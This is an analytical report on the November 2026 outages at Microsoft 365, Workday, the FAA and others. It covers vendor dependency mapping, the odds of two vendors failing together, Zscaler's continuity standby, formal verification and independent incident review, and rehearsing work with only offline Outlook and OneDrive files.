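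The trade site CIO Dive concentrated on how much of a company can depend on one supplier. Gross (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage underscores enterprise resiliency issues*, quotes analysts at the research firm Gartner, who called Microsoft 365 the "connective tissue" of many enterprises. These companies use it not only for email but also to manage employees' identities, check their devices and run security tools and AI, so a fault in one place spreads to all of that work. *Ausfall cloudbasierter IT-Infrastruktur*, from the German site data://disrupted, similarly notes that threat monitoring, phishing protection and device management also stopped working during the outage.

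The argument suits customers better than it suits the organisations whose own systems broke. Chase's failure was in hardware on its own premises, and the bank has to know the cause to prevent a repeat. Customers also need to know something about causes before they buy a backup, because a spare system with the same software can fail from the same bug, and one that continuously copies data will copy bad data too.

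### Mapping what a payroll depends on

A company can't plan for losing a service until it knows which work would stop. Microsoft's *Developing your business continuity plan* tells customers to identify and rank their business functions and find out which ones need Microsoft 365, on the expectation that the service will sometimes fail. This exercise is called dependency mapping.

Take an invented company that pays 400 employees on the last Friday of each month. Its bank needs the payment file by noon on the Wednesday before. The company could map its payroll like this:

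1. Write down the result and the deadline. The result is 400 correct payments, and the deadline that matters is Wednesday noon.
2. List what people do to get there, in order, by asking the people who do it.
3. For each action, list everything the person touches, including reminders, spreadsheets and phones.
4. For each of those, list what it needs in turn. Many will need the same network and the same identity provider, a service that checks who a user is and then admits that user to many applications.
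5. Ask the important suppliers what they depend on, such as the company that hosts their software.
6. Cross out one item at a time and work out when the company would miss the deadline.

The result might look like this:

| Action | What the person uses | What that needs in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Managers approve hours | Workday; an email reminder | Company sign-in; Microsoft 365; Workday's hosting |
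| Clerk calculates pay | Payroll software; a bonus spreadsheet in a shared folder | Company sign-in; Microsoft 365; the supplier of tax tables |
| Finance director approves the total | Email | Company sign-in; Microsoft 365 |
| Clerk sends the file | The bank's website; a code sent by text message | Internet connection; mobile network; the bank's systems |

Company sign-in and Microsoft 365 each appear in three of the four rows. If Microsoft also provides the sign-in, they are one dependency, and buying better payroll software would do little to reduce it. Only the last action needs neither, so the clerk could send last month's file again and correct the differences later. Some people would get the wrong overtime, and somebody would have to remove anyone who had left, but nearly everyone would be paid. This works only if the company has kept a copy of the file somewhere the clerk can reach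 without the usual sign-in.

The sixth step is to consider the date of the failure. *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) reports that Workday's failure cut employees off from timekeeping and payroll information on Friday 13 November, and that Workday resolved it on Saturday. That would have been a nuisance for the invented company, whose payroll file was due on 25 November, but the same failure on the 25th would have delayed everyone's pay.

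If technical staff map a company's dependencies on their own, they may list only servers and networks. *What the AWS Outage Exposed About Continuity, Dependency, and Real Resilience* (2025), which the security company CyberSecOp wrote after an earlier outage at Amazon's cloud business, also lists payments, personnel systems, payroll tools, sign-in and DNS, the directory that computers use to find one another on the internet.

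A map that starts from tasks can miss alarms, because nobody has a task until the alarm arrives. On 13 November a faulty dosing system put too much chlorine into the pool at a hotel in Brühl, Germany. *Email stopped for a day* (Heaton, 2026), citing a report in The Register, says the monitoring system detected the problem and emailed the hotel's staff, but the warning never arrived. Chlorine gas escaped, paramedics checked more than 15 people, and five went to hospital. Heaton, whose firm sells technology advice, points out that many small businesses also rely on email to learn of failed backups, power cuts and cold rooms warming up. Most of them could send these warnings by text message as well at very little cost.

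Suppliers' suppliers are the hardest part to map. Chief information officers in a discussion that KPMG summarised in 2024 noted that regulated industries such as finance have more rules about these indirect suppliers. A small customer in another industry may get no answer when it asks Workday which companies host its systems. A map would still have shown the customer that payroll stops when Workday does, which is most of what it needs for planning, although no map would have shown that Workday's recovery system could reach live data.

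### How often two vendors fail together

Mark Neely, who sells advisory and board services, sets companies a harder test in *Outages are now a strategy problem* (2026), asking whether a business could trade for 48 hours when two of its vendors fail in the same week. A company that used both Microsoft 365 and Workday came close to this in November. Microsoft's main disruption ended late on Friday morning, and Workday restricted access to its systems the same day. Forty-eight hours is about twice the official length of the Microsoft outage, but it isn't excessive, because Microsoft needed about 36 hours in all to clear the email backlog.

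Neely bases the case for testing two failures at once on the AI critic Gary Marcus's argument that AI is speeding up the writing of faulty code, the work of software agents with broad access, and attacks on both. If so, Neely argues, failures stop being independent and come in clusters, which most continuity planners assume cannot happen.

Independence makes an enormous difference to the numbers. The figures that follow are invented. Two vendors are each down for two days a year, at random. The chance that the first is down on a given day is 2/365, and the chance that both are down is that number squared. Over a year this gives

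365 × (2/365) × (2/365) ≈ 0.011 shared days,

or one day in about 91 years. Few boards would pay to prepare for that. Now let the second vendor be down on 5 per cent of the first vendor's bad days, perhaps because both rent computers from the same cloud company. They then share 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years. Neither vendor has become any less reliable. Each is still down for two days a year, but the overlap is about nine times as large.

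The planner has to look for shared dependencies in the map, because the change would not show up in each vendor's separate record. The company's own history would not show it, because ten years with no shared outage would not be unusual at either rate.

Neely's test requires only two failures in the same week among all of a company's vendors, which makes coincidences much more common. Suppose each vendor has one two-day outage a year, in a random week. Two particular vendors will fail in the same week about once in 52 years. But ten vendors form 45 pairs, and the chance that at least two of the ten fail in the same week of any given year is about 60 per cent, even if the failures are unrelated. The same arithmetic explains why two people in a small group often share a birthday. If each vendor had such an outage only once in five years, a company with ten vendors would expect two to fail in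 the same week about once in 29 years.

So a bad week can happen without a common cause, and the November outages are poor evidence that AI has begun to make failures cluster. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine failures from the period, adding Anthropic and the hotel company Marriott to the usual seven. Hochstein, who writes about software incidents, found explicit reports of patching work only for the NSA's failure. Neely's test still applies, because a company with ten critical vendors should expect two of them to fail close together sooner or later, whether or not Marcus is right about AI.

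### Kerravala's example, Zscaler

Kerravala's example of resilience is Zscaler, whose cloud service checks each connection between its customers' employees and the applications they use. Nearly everything those employees do online depends on the service, so if it disappeared, they could lose access to applications that were still working.

Zscaler sells a standby, the Business Continuity Cloud, for a failure of its whole platform. The standard contract covers smaller problems, such as a failed data centre or a slow connection. The standby has its own data centres, network and DNS, and enough capacity for all of a customer's traffic. The main platform copies sign-in and policy data to it, in one direction only, and in an emergency the standby runs from the last known good state, which nobody can edit. Software upgrades and security updates go to the main platform first, so a faulty one should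 damage that platform before it reaches the standby. *Resilience Isn’t Enough* (2026), published by Equinix, which provides the standby's infrastructure, adds that the two environments have separate systems for installing new code.

Some of these features address problems seen in November. The FAA's backup communications lacked a separate network, and Workday's recovery system apparently altered live data, which one-way copying is meant to prevent. But a standby that received upgrades a few weeks late would still have had Microsoft's bug, because the bug ran for more than three months before it did any harm.

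The standby also shares laptop software and security rules with the main service. Employees don't have to switch software or log in again, and administrators have only one set of rules to maintain. Zscaler presents this as the advantage over hiring a second vendor, and it is a real one. But a fault in the laptop software, or a mistaken rule already copied from the main platform, could affect both services. Sign-in may also need its own arrangements. Okta's *Identity Continuity at the Edge* (2026) describes separate continuity mechanisms for Okta's identity service and for Zscaler's service, and neither replaces the other.

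Customers pay extra for the Business Continuity Cloud. In an earlier column, Kerravala (2023) praised Zscaler for including resilience features free, on the principle that customers shouldn't pay more to reach a service they already pay for. The Business Continuity Cloud falls short of that standard, although a complete spare environment for each customer costs far more to run than an added feature. According to RingCentral's short biography *Zeus Kerravala*, his firm ZK Research advises technology vendors as well as buyers and investors. That is a reason to compare the product with others, though it doesn't show that Zscaler paid for the favourable example. Dark Reading has reported outages at Zscaler itself. Merritt Maxim of the research firm Forrester told the publication that companies often fail to plan for cloud outages because of how they perceive the risk.

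Five days after the column appeared, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler. KBY Technologies' *CrowdStrike Buys Zscaler for $43.9bn* notes that nothing changes until the deal closes. After that, a company that uses CrowdStrike to protect its laptops and Zscaler to protect its network will have one supplier instead of two. Zscaler's *When the Unthinkable Happens* had promoted the standby by citing a faulty update from "a leading security vendor" that crippled millions of machines, a description that fits CrowdStrike's update of July 2024.

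### A second provider, a manual service or a wait

A company that has found a critical dependency can pay for a second provider, prepare to do some of the work by hand, or accept that the work will stop during an outage.

A company that adds a second provider can duplicate a service, so that either provider can do the whole job, or split its services, with email from one provider and payroll from another. With the invented vendors that are each down for two days a year, a good duplicate cuts the lost time from two days to a small fraction of one. Splitting makes it less likely that everything stops at once, but at least one service is down on almost four days a year. The payroll in the earlier example needs both email and personnel records, so getting those from separate providers could double the number of days on which it stops. The advice in Gross to rely on "a diversity of providers"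 could mean either duplicating or splitting.

A company could duplicate its email by running Google Workspace beside Microsoft 365, with software that keeps the two synchronised. Connecting Software, which sells such software, recommends this arrangement in *August 31 Microsoft Outage*, written after an earlier Microsoft failure. Employees can then switch to Google when Microsoft fails, but the company has two sets of accounts to secure and another piece of software that can break. data://disrupted acknowledges that companies have sensible reasons for using one supplier, since the products work better together and need less administration.

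The switch between providers is often the weak point. InfoQ's *High Availability Is Not Resilience* describes a case in which a routine upgrade to encryption software broke the automatic checks a network used to identify healthy regions. The network stopped sending traffic to a working region, while the internal dashboards showed nothing wrong. SC Media's *Cloud resilience model invalidated by systemic threats* (2026), which summarises an InformationWeek report, warns that a provider's recovery tools can fail along with the provider. Engineers then have to improvise, and recovery takes days. It also says that networks spanning several clouds can redirect traffic within 60 seconds. Both may be true, since the 60-second figure applies to a company that has already built and automated the connection.

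Regular practice is the best way for a company to find out which of the two it would get. Zscaler lets customers force their users onto the standby every three to six months for compliance testing. Forrester's *Cloudflare’s Outage* recommends experiments that show how a company's digital services would behave if a core service failed.

A second set of invented numbers shows how these risks affect the choice. The main service is again down for two days a year. A manual service costs $20,000 a year to prepare and saves half the loss. A second provider costs $150,000 a year. It is also down on 5 per cent of those days, and the switch to it fails one time in five, so it helps on 76 per cent of them. The table adds the cost of each remedy to the loss that remains.

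| Loss per day of stoppage | Accept the stoppage | Manual service | Second provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $154,800 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 | $198,000 |
| $1 million | $2 million | $1.02 million | $630,000 |

Waiting is cheapest if a day's stoppage costs less than $20,000, the manual service is cheapest between $20,000 and $250,000, and the second provider is cheapest above that. Most of the second provider's remaining losses come from the unreliable switch rather than from days when both vendors are down. A company that already has a duplicate would therefore gain more from practising the switch than from searching for a more independent vendor.

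The thresholds depend on how often the service fails. If it is down for two days every ten years instead of two days every year, they rise tenfold, and a second provider is worth the cost only for a company that loses more than $2.5 million per day of outage. If a long outage would bankrupt a company, that company has reason to spend more than these averages suggest.

Companies should estimate the daily loss themselves, task by task, because the published averages are of little use. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a report by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. The report puts the average loss from unplanned outages at $300 million a year among 2,000 of the world's largest companies, and the cost of downtime at up to $15,000 a minute. Together, these figures would mean that the average company in that group was down for at least two weeks a year.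 They presumably include partial failures of many separate systems, so neither figure gives the cost of a day without email at a company of 400 people.

Working by hand also creates a backlog that grows the longer the outage lasts. If staff can do half the normal work by hand, they are a full day behind after two days. If they can then work 20 per cent faster than usual, they need five days to catch up. After a week's stoppage they would need more than 17. In KPMG's summary, the chief information officer of a global carmaker wondered whether the company could last three, five or seven days. It may well be able to last three days but not seven.

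There is little direct evidence that using several providers reduces downtime. Codekeeper, which sells software recovery services, says that enterprises which distribute critical functions across independent systems have 17 per cent fewer outages and recover faster. This is weak support for buying a duplicate, because the claim is about splitting functions rather than duplicating them, and firms that can afford independent systems probably also have better engineers. The 17 per cent figure also doesn't measure how long outages lasted. Even if it is accurate, it is far below the 76 per cent of bad days that the second provider covers in the invented example, which already allows for a poor switch between providers.

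Analysts who advise large companies have urged restraint. After two outages at the internet company Cloudflare, Gartner's *First Take* (2025) told technology leaders to strengthen resilience but "resist overreactions". The consultancy Deloitte says in a paper on IT outages that companies must accept some risk, especially where duplicate systems are not feasible. For the invented payroll, a saved copy of last month's file and a second way to reach the bank would probably be enough. A duplicate system would cost far more and would help only if Workday failed in the few days before the file was due.

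## The view that companies must be able to show how their systems behave

Companies like Workday that run a service have to prevent outages as well as prepare for them. Several commentators think the boards of such companies should ask for evidence instead of accepting assurances that all is well, but they disagree about what would count as evidence. One wants executives to know whether their defences would survive an attack, and two former White House officials want mathematical proof that critical systems obey their most important rules. A former head of a federal review board wants someone independent to investigate after a failure.

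### Andriani's suggestion of an attack

In *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, a Fortune commentary of 17 November, Andriani (2026) argued that the organisations had been too quick to say that nobody had attacked them. Matthew Andriani runs MazeBolt, which sells tests of defences against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. In such an attack, many computers under an attacker's control send a service so much traffic that real users can't get through.

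Andriani points out that a flood of connection attempts overwhelmed the FAA's routers, which he calls "the textbook definition" of a denial-of-service attack. He adds that a first-day statement of "no indication" of an attack is weaker than a forensic finding that rules one out. He also thinks organisations have a motive to say "technical issue", because an attack prompts regulators, investors and customers to ask how it got through. He wants organisations to give a better explanation.

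Some of what Andriani wrote was fair at the time. FAA head Bryan Bedford had said that the router explanation did not fully account for the failure. But Andriani also wrote that nobody had disclosed a root cause, which was no longer true of Microsoft. Customers had received its preliminary report two days earlier, and Constantin had described the July defect on 16 November.

Later findings are strong evidence against an attack. An overload looks much the same whoever causes it, so investigators have to trace the traffic to its source. The FAA's inquiry pointed to two sites on its own network. According to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), the agency then disabled the same function on more than 60 other routers and paused installations, which is how an organisation responds to faulty equipment. Microsoft's servers locked up under ordinary traffic,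 and no public evidence suggests that a flood of outside traffic hit Chase.

The argument about motives is also weaker than it seems. Rahmanan (2026), in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, observes that an attack would at least imply that stopping American aviation took expertise and a determined enemy. The official account is more embarrassing, because people who were only trying to keep the system running brought it down. An organisation protecting its reputation might well prefer to blame a hostile power.

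### What an attack test would tell a board

Andriani's main advice is that every executive should ask, "if someone tried, would ours hold?", a question he says most can't answer. This advice does not depend on his theory.

His evidence comes from a survey that MazeBolt (2025) commissioned of 300 security leaders at banks, insurers and other financial firms. Nearly all reported damaging DDoS attacks in the previous 12 months, and 86 per cent tested their defences once a year or less. These figures don't show that more frequent testing would have prevented the damage. If "nearly all" means 95 per cent, then out of every 100 firms, 14 tested more than once a year and only five escaped damage, so at least nine of the 14 frequent testers suffered damage too.

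He makes a better case in an interview, TechStrong TV's *Why Your DDoS Defenses Are Failing*. By his count, a company with 100 online services has at least 15,000 points that an attacker could try, so an occasional test covers very little. In the survey, 83 per cent of firms ran fewer than 100 simulated attacks, less than 1 per cent of 15,000. MazeBolt proposes running thousands of simulations continuously, without disrupting the service. The numbers are the company's own, but the reasoning is sound, since a defence's configuration may have changed since it passed last year's test.

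Such tests would probably have missed the November faults, because they check whether hostile traffic gets past a company's defences. Microsoft's traffic was legitimate, so no filter should have stopped it, and the FAA's flood began inside the network. A board could have asked Andriani's question in October and received an excellent answer without learning about either weakness. The question is useful for a bank that fears attackers, but it covers only one cause of outages.

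### The software understanding gap

Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring write in *We worked at the White House, and we've seen these cyber crises* (Fortune, 28 November 2026) that, in their experience, the organisations responsible for critical systems "could not say with confidence how those systems would behave" in normal, abnormal or hostile conditions. They call this the software understanding gap, a term that also appears in the title of a US government guide from January 2025. Rajan and Ring worked at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director from 2022 to 2025 and then founded Atalanta, which sells mathematical verification of critical systems.

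Most of their examples are attacks. At the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems belonging to an American satellite company, cutting off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. In 2023 Rajan and Ring met about 300 operators from 125 space companies and found that the main contractors knew little about the risks their subcontractors introduced. Their 2024 White House report, *Back to the Building Blocks*, warned that removing every known flaw would not be enough, because unknown flaws and unexpected interactions would remain. It recommended programming languages that prevent common memory errors, more secure chip designs, and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking what a system can do. Five months later the faulty CrowdStrike update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, though no one had attacked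 the system.

Rajan and Ring see the November outages as a repeat of that episode. Three of the failures fit their description well. Workday said in a notice quoted by Digital Matters that recovery services "unexpectedly connected to Production databases". Microsoft ran its defective update for months without suspecting anything. L3Harris published its account of the clash between two types of router 17 days after the ground stop.

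But every accident surprises the people in charge, or they would have prevented it, so the November failures can't show that these organisations understood their systems less well than others do, or that they could have understood them better at a reasonable price. Microsoft's case comes closest to showing this, because it could have tested the update on the newer machines it was already using. Rajan and Ring also cite an estimate that poor software quality costs the United States at least $2.41 trillion a year. That figure covers far more than unexpected behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate what formal methods would save.

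### A rule checked in every permitted state

Rajan and Ring begin their case for formal methods by pointing out that testing shows how a system behaves only in the cases somebody thought to try. A formal method starts with a precise description of the system, called a model, and a precise rule the system must obey, called a specification. A computer then checks whether the model could ever break the rule.

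In an invented example, a company has a live payroll database and a standby copy in a recovery environment. The rule is that the recovery environment must never write to the live database. It could do so only while the network link between the two sites is open and the recovery software has both the live database's address and its password.

The company has two routine procedures. Weekly maintenance opens the link so that the standby can copy fresh data, then closes it. A recovery rehearsal loads the live address and password to check that they are correct, then removes them. Engineers test each procedure, and both pass because maintenance uses only the standby's password and the rehearsal runs with the link closed.

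A program called a model checker doesn't stop there. It starts from the normal state and follows every step that the procedures permit, in every order, until it has reached every possible state. Here there are four:

| Maintenance | Rehearsal | Link | Address and password | Can recovery software write to the live database? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Closed | Standby | No |
| On | Off | Open | Standby | No |
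| Off | On | Closed | Live | No |
| On | On | Open | Live | Yes |

The procedures don't forbid the last state, and neither test tried it. The model checker reports a route to it, which is to start maintenance and then start a rehearsal before maintenance has finished. If an engineer adds a rule that no rehearsal may start while the link is open, the checker finds another route, in which the rehearsal starts first and maintenance then opens the link. The checker finds no route to that state only when each procedure has to wait for the other to finish.

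A careful engineer might have noticed this clash by reading the two procedures side by side. With 20 procedures, there are more than a million combinations of on and off. Testing all 190 pairs would catch the clash in the table, but it could miss a fault that needs three procedures at once. With 60 procedures there are more than a billion billion combinations, too many for a computer to visit one by one. Engineers can then prove the rule by logic instead:

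1. Recovery software can reach the live database only while the link is open.
2. The link is open only during maintenance.
3. No rehearsal can run during maintenance, so the software has only the standby's password.
4. The standby's password doesn't open the live database.

The other 58 procedures make no difference as long as none of them touches the link, the address or the passwords, which the proof must also show. A proof has a great advantage over testing because four lines of reasoning cover every combination, including those nobody imagined.

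The example resembles Workday's failure, which happened while the company was validating weekly maintenance for its recovery systems. But Workday has not said which settings allowed the connection, so nobody outside the company can tell whether such a check would have caught it.

### What a proof leaves out

The rule that the recovery environment must never write to live data may itself be wrong, because in a real disaster that environment has to become the live system. The company therefore needs an exception for declared disasters. But if an operator can declare a disaster by mistake, the software can follow the rule and still damage the data. The rule also covers only writing, so recovery software could still slow the payroll to a halt by sending the live database too many read requests.

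Speed is a problem for Microsoft's case too. A server can take an hour to answer and still satisfy a rule that it must give the right answer. To catch the July defect, someone would have had to specify how quickly the gateway servers must respond under a given load, and then model how tasks queue on machines with many processor cores. An ordinary load test on the right machines would have been much easier.

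A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the model. Wayne (2026), in *How to Find Resilience Bugs in Systems that Don't Exist*, a talk for software engineers, treats these assumptions as one of the basic principles of formal methods. He recommends adversarial non-determinism, which roughly means assuming that whatever the designer doesn't control will happen in the worst possible way. This helps even teams that never write a proof, but it can't supply facts they lack. To prove that the FAA's network was safe, L3Harris would have needed an accurate model of both types of router, including software owned by their manufacturer. Hardware presents the same problem, because a proof about a program usually assumes that the chip running it works.

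A correct proof about a model may not apply to the software itself. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) deals with this problem in two widely used programs. Raft is a method by which several computers agree on the same sequence of records, so the group can keep working if one fails. Its design already had a proof, but programmers can make mistakes when they turn a design into code. Antithesis, which sells software testing, used AI and a modelling language called TLA+ to describe the Raft software from HashiCorp and the etcd project as it actually runs. It still had to test whether the models matched the software, and did so with trace validation, which compares records of the running program with what the model allows.

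### Whether companies can afford it

For decades the main objection to formal methods was their cost. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* explains that proving software correct used to require specialists, but AI models using the proof language Lean can now do part of the work.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the largest example. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse), with an average of nearly 1.5 million lines of proof per library. The proofs apply to the compiled code that computers run, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the program correctly.

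A program checks each step, so nobody has to read all 180 million lines, which would be impossible. People still have to read the properties and decide whether they are the right ones. For example, a library can have every security property on the list and still round a tax payment incorrectly. In the podcast interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean and a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, discusses why specifications matter more as AI writes more of the code.

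Some supporters want governments to lead the work. In August, Shafto, Ono and Kominers called for mathematical verification to become a national mission in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (2026). A company can start without waiting for that. TLA+ and Lean are free, so it can try the method on a single rule without hiring Atalanta or anyone else, although it will need somebody who can write the rule correctly.

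Rajan and Ring have an obvious interest in selling verification, but it works well for a short list of rules that a company can state exactly and whose breach would be disastrous. One such rule is that a recovery system must be kept away from live data. A requirement like "email must keep working" depends on thousands of machines, several suppliers and the number of people who log in that morning, so load tests, staged rollout and a way to work without the service help more than verification does. A sensible board would ask which few rules its technology team has proved or could prove, and wouldn't expect a proof of the whole system.

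### Whether people can check what AI changes

Claudia Roda, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI and human rights, writes for people who manage privacy and AI inside organisations. She is concerned with an ordinary kind of evidence, a person's judgement that a change is safe. She sees the weak safeguards at Microsoft and the FAA as a warning, because such weakness will matter more as AI tools make changes faster than people can check or fully understand them. Responsible use of AI therefore depends partly on whether people can keep up with reviewing those changes.

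A small shortfall in that capacity quickly creates a large backlog. Suppose that a team can properly review 40 changes a day and AI tools begin to produce 50. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting, a full week's work for the reviewers. Managers will then be tempted to let reviewers skim. If the reviewers spend a fifth less time on each change, they can keep up with all 50, and the company will still record a human approval for every one. The company would formally meet Goldstein's demand for approval by somebody who understands the system, but that approval would be a weaker check.

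Approval is useful evidence only if the reviewer had time to understand the change. A company can easily check this by picking a few approved changes each month and asking the reviewers what could go wrong with each one and how to undo it. If the reviewers can't answer, the team needs to make fewer changes or hire more reviewers.

Formal methods could reduce some of the reviewers' workload, because a person can read a four-line rule more carefully than 4,000 lines of code. Roda's argument is a reasonable forecast about AI-made changes, but nothing known about the Microsoft and FAA failures suggests that the reviewers had too much to do.

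### Who investigates afterwards

When a system behaves unexpectedly, its operator usually writes the explanation. Robert Silvers, a former homeland security official, told Hanson that somebody independent should examine serious incidents so that others can learn from them. Silvers used to chair the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of government and industry specialists that first met in 2022. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation into Chinese hacking of telephone networks, and the board has had none since.

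Without the board, organisations have largely investigated themselves. The FAA is examining the ground stop alongside L3Harris, the contractor whose work is in question. Microsoft wrote its own report, and the NSA issued a short statement. No federal agency has published a single account covering all the failures. Lauren Zabierek, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, contrasts this with air crashes, after which investigators establish the cause, share what they learned and change the standards.

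The best evidence for Silvers's view comes from the board's 2024 review of an intrusion into government email accounts held by Microsoft. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, recalls the board's conclusion that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", and that the company had relied on a customer to detect the theft. Microsoft would be very unlikely to write either statement about itself. An outsider could now ask why Microsoft tested its July update on weaker machines and whether any engineer objected. Companies have little reason to answer such questions in a notice to customers.

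But the old board might not have helped in November. It had no power to compel evidence, and it could review an incident only if the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA assigned it. Its charter covered events that caused serious harm, whether intended or not, but none of its three completed reviews concerned an accident. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that nothing prevented conflicts of interest among its members. The board was also slow. Its report on Microsoft came out about 11 months after the intrusion, while Microsoft issued its final report on the November outage after eight days.

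Two proposals in Congress would create a successor to the old board. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 17 November, would set up an investigations board inside CISA. Senator Ed Markey's proposal from September would make the board independent and let it subpoena evidence, which would address the criticism of the old board more directly. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January.

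Silvers now leads the national security practice at the law firm Ropes & Gray. He has no testing or verification product to sell, though his firm could gain work from companies under investigation. His argument is strong for failures that affect a whole country, such as the ground stop, and weaker as advice to a single company, which can't create a federal board and shouldn't wait a year for its findings.

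### Reading a company's own report

Rosenzweig calls the explanations so far "self-serving" but says they may be accurate. Companies can still learn from them if they give more weight to admissions than to excuses. Microsoft's statement that its tests had concentrated on the wrong hardware is probably true, because the company gained nothing by disclosing it. L3Harris's claim that the lasting fix must come from a manufacturer needs confirmation from that manufacturer or the FAA.

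According to Microsoft's final report, the defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online uses and was not present in the standard version of Windows, so companies that run their own Windows servers have nothing to repair. They can still check for the same two weaknesses by comparing their test machines with the ones in service and by trying to reverse a change that is three months old.

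Workday has published less. Digital Matters could not reconcile Workday's notice to customers, which mentions one group of live systems, with a spokesperson's reported statement that the disruption affected two data centres. The site advises customers to ask Workday how it keeps recovery tests away from live data. A useful answer would include what physically or technically prevents tests from connecting to live data, who last tried to make that connection, and what they found, not just an assurance that Workday takes separation seriously.

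## How to rehearse a day without cloud files, email or normal sign-in

A customer can find out in a morning how its staff would manage without Workday or Microsoft, even if it never gets a full answer from either company. In a 24 November briefing for the technology news site Implicator.ai, Marcus Schuler proposed a one-page rehearsal for small teams, covering offline files, emergency sign-in and payments that may or may not have gone through.

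Schuler opens with Kenneth Goh, a director of private wealth management at the broker UOB Kay Hian, who was travelling for work in Malaysia when Microsoft 365 failed. According to The Business Times' *Microsoft outage sends traders back to phones and fax* (2026), Goh could still speak to clients over patchy phone calls, but he couldn't get the market updates he uses to advise them. "If the outage crosses 24 hours, then we'd be in the red zone," he said. By Microsoft's count, the main outage ended ten minutes short of 24 hours, running from 12:20 a.m. on Friday to 12:10 a.m. on Saturday in Singapore and Malaysia and covering the entire working day.

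Goh could fall back on telephoning his clients, but he had little to tell them once they answered. He would have passed a test that checked only whether staff could make the calls. A rehearsal should therefore follow a whole piece of work from start to finish.

Most work that relies on cloud files, email or normal sign-in can probably wait. Channel Africa's *Faxes, phones* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that most of the affected organisations still had their core systems, while trading and administration slowed in places. CNA's *'Microsoft-sponsored holiday': Singapore workers scramble to cope with global outage* (2026) reported that workers in Singapore switched to other channels or put tasks on hold. But The Business Times reported that some banks there could not complete financing deals. The luxury group Richemont also briefly delayed its earnings statement. A small team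 should rehearse the one or two jobs that have deadlines like these.

### Files that are listed but not stored

A Windows computer can show a file in a folder without holding a copy of it. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, does this by default to save disk space. Microsoft's *Save disk space with OneDrive Files On-Demand for Windows* explains the icons that appear beside each file:

| Icon | Where the file is | Does it open without a connection? |
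|---|---|---|
| Blue cloud | Only on Microsoft's servers | No |
| Green tick | On the computer, because somebody opened it there | Yes, until Windows or the user frees the space |
| Green circle with a white tick | On the computer, because the user chose "Always keep on this device" | Yes |

The folder looks complete in all three cases. Windows can display thumbnails of files that aren't stored on the computer, and a search will find those files by name, though not by their contents. Someone who checks the folder the evening before a trip may notice nothing wrong.

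A Windows feature called Storage Sense can turn files with a green tick back into online-only ones after a period the user has chosen, so a price list that opened offline in March may not do so in November. Only the "Always keep" setting prevents this. If the user applies it to a folder, OneDrive also downloads any new files that colleagues add.

People mostly have trouble opening files that their colleagues created. A file created on another device arrives as online-only, so the person who wrote a contract can open it on a disconnected laptop, but the person covering for them sees only its name. A rehearsal in which people test only their own files will miss this problem.

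The November outages cut off access to data but left it intact, according to Watson (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage Lessons*. Watson writes for Veeam, which sells backups. OneDrive was among the services still down in some areas after more than 15 hours, according to Lim (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage puts Singapore businesses' contingency plans to the test*. For a single day, a copy already on the laptop would usually have been enough, and it takes up only disk space.

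### Why an old attachment may not open

Outlook also keeps local copies, but how far back they go depends on the version. The new Outlook for Windows keeps 30 days by default, with options of 7, 90 and 180 days, according to Microsoft's instructions. Classic Outlook normally keeps 12 months. Windows Latest's *Outlook offline upgrade for Windows 11* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft was adding options of one and two years to the new version.

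Suppose a customer emailed a signed order on 2 September and a clerk needed it on 12 November, 71 days later. The new Outlook would not have the order at its default setting, which reaches back only to mid-October, but would have it at the 90-day setting. Classic Outlook would have it if set to 12 months. Two people could therefore get different results from the same search. Microsoft's *Only a subset of your Exchange mailbox items are synchronized in Outlook* gives classic Outlook's default as one, three or 12 months, depending on the size of the hard disk.

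A message can also be on the laptop without its attachment. Microsoft's *Outlook* (2025), a notice to administrators, says the new Outlook opens attachments offline only if the user has turned on both offline email and offline attachments, and only for messages from the period and folders saved offline. An administrator can override the user's choice. itelio's *Offline attachments policy for the new Outlook for Windows*, which reproduces a later Microsoft notice, describes an administrator control that Microsoft planned to introduce in April 2026, with offline attachments allowed by default. If the disk is nearly full, Outlook may save fewer items than the settings specify or turn off offline access.

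The most common problem may be finding a link where you expected an attachment. People often email a link to a file in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files, and the link needs a connection however recent the message is. The sender of an important document can avoid this by attaching the file itself.

Someone covering for a colleague can't see shared folders offline in the new Outlook, although they can see a shared mailbox if they have added it as an account. They can also write replies and press "Send" while offline, but the replies wait in the Outbox until the connection returns, so a person in a hurry could easily think they had been sent.

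### Stale copies and exposed ones

When the connection fails, a local copy stops receiving other people's changes. If two people edit their own copies of a rota, somebody has to combine them afterwards. The simplest precaution is to let only one named person change each important file during an outage, and to put the time in the filename of every new version.

Deleted messages can return too. Suppose an assistant permanently deletes a cancelled order from the server while a manager with a disconnected laptop moves the saved copy into another folder. When the laptop reconnects, Outlook uploads the moved copy and the cancelled order is back in the mailbox. Microsoft calls this expected behaviour, so a company that works from its inbox has reason to check the day's orders after the service returns.

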